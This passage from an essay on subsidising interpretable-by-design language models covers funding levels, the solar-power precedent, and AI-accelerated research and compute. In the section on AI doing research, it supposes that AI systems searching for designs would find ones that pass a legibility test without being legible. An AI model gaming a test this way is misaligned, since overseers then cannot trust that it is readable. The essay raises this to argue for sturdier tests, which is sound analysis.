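- The US National Science Foundation gave $9 million to the National Deep Inference Fabric, which lets academics examine large open models.
- Open Philanthropy, a funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, offered about $40 million in 2025 for AI safety research in 21 areas, including interpretability.
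- The UK's AI Security Institute started a £15 million fund for alignment research in 2025.

These amounts total less than $300 million over several years, even if all the general safety money went to interpretability. Most of the money supports post-hoc tools. Only the investment in Guide Labs clearly went to language models that are interpretable by design, and it is less than 1% of the assumed cost of the small-experiment programme. OpenAI paid for its work on weight-sparse transformers from its own budget, so private laboratories sometimes fund such research without outside money.

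Because spending has been low and few people have tried to make readable models efficient, a modest grant might still produce large and easy improvements. But some of those would be one-off corrections, such as replacing a slow routine, so a few early successes wouldn't show that a 4.75-fold gain could continue for five years.

### Solar power as a precedent

Solar power is the best-measured case of a subsidised technology that caught up. Solar panels cost about $100 a watt in the mid-1970s, in roughly today's money, and less than $0.40 by 2019. Each time cumulative production doubled, the price fell by roughly a fifth to a quarter.

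Several buyers paid for that experience in turn. Satellites used solar cells from 1958 because they had few other sources of power. Japan began subsidising rooftop panels in 1994, at first covering about half their cost, and phased the payments out over the next decade. Germany guaranteed the owners of new panels a high price for their electricity for 20 years, with a lower price for each later group. Estimates of what its electricity customers committed to pay exceed €100 billion. Chinese manufacturers then greatly expanded production. China ended national subsidies for most new solar plants in 2021, and construction continued to grow, so solar meets the definition of tipping, at least in China.

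The precedent supports large, declining subsidies, but AI differs from it in important ways.

Every fall in the price of solar panels narrowed the gap with rivals because those rivals hardly improved. A coal plant, for example, costs about as much to build and run as it did decades ago. If readable models followed a solar-like curve, with costs falling 20% each time cumulative production doubled, they would need about 10 doublings to close a tenfold cost gap with a rival that didn't improve. If dense models improved threefold a year for five years, readable models would need about 35 doublings to catch up in that time, or seven a year, which means cumulative production would have to grow 128-fold annually.

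Manufacturers also make billions of nearly identical solar cells and can try a small change on each batch, while developers train only a few frontier models a year. Small experiments are the closest equivalent to those batches in AI, which is another reason to fund many of them.

Finally, solar power is as useful as coal power while the sun shines, so a homeowner with a subsidised panel gave up nothing in quality. A company that used a readable model with a penalty of 10 would get weaker answers or pay far more for them. A discovery about readable networks may also improve dense ones, whereas better solar cells didn't improve coal plants.

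### When AI does the research

All of these calculations assume a constant pace of progress, which may no longer hold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how much AI is speeding up the company's work. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's estimate that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models are probably improving about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the multiple were 1.3 or 3, and it attributes perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. The public can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

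Doubling the rate of progress squares the yearly gain, since two years of improvement then fit into one. Applied to the example, a threefold gain becomes ninefold:

| What AI speeds up | Dense gain per year | Readable gain per year | Penalty, starting from 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3 | 4.75 | 1 after five years |
| Both, by 2 times | 9 | 22.6 | 1 after two and a half years |
| Dense by 2 times, readable by 1.41 times | 9 | 9 | Stays at 10 |
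| Only dense, by 2 times | 9 | 4.75 | 243 after five years |

If AI helps both lines equally, the subsidy for frontier runs falls from $19 billion to about $13 billion. If it helps only dense models, the same payments achieve nothing. The dense line's efficiency gains may have accelerated even more than the table assumes. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that overall progress also depends on training compute, so efficiency would have to improve two to three times as fast to double the pace of overall progress.

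AI's strengths probably favour dense models for now. An AI system can try thousands of changes to a dense model and keep those that lower the loss, because a computer can measure the loss automatically. Whether people understand a network, however, is partly a matter of judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Designing a good test of legibility seems to be similar work.

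Much of the engineering is easy to check, however, because a computer can measure how fast a sparse routine runs, how small a circuit is, or how much compute a readable model needs to reach a target loss. If people wrote a trustworthy test of legibility, AI systems could search for designs that passed it with the least compute. They would also search for designs that passed without being legible, so the test would need to be much harder to fool than the concept measures now in use.

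Access to compute may decide who benefits. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI caused less than half of the acceleration once the growth in computing power for experiments is counted. He uses a formula in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI does the work of ten times as many researchers but compute stays fixed, progress speeds up by a factor of 10^0.55, or about 3.5. If compute also grows tenfold, it speeds up by a factor of 10. A grant that gave a university free access to AI agents but few chips would therefore waste much of the agents' work. As AI takes over more of the labour, a funder of interpretable models should spend a growing share of its money on compute.

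Tadepalli thinks his result favours regulations that restrict research compute. Such limits could matter more to readable models than any subsidy, because they would slow progress on dense models and bring AI closer to the case Acemoglu and colleagues describe, where the leading technology stops improving while the lagging one catches up. The limits would have to exempt research on readable designs, and regulators would again need a way to tell which designs people can read.
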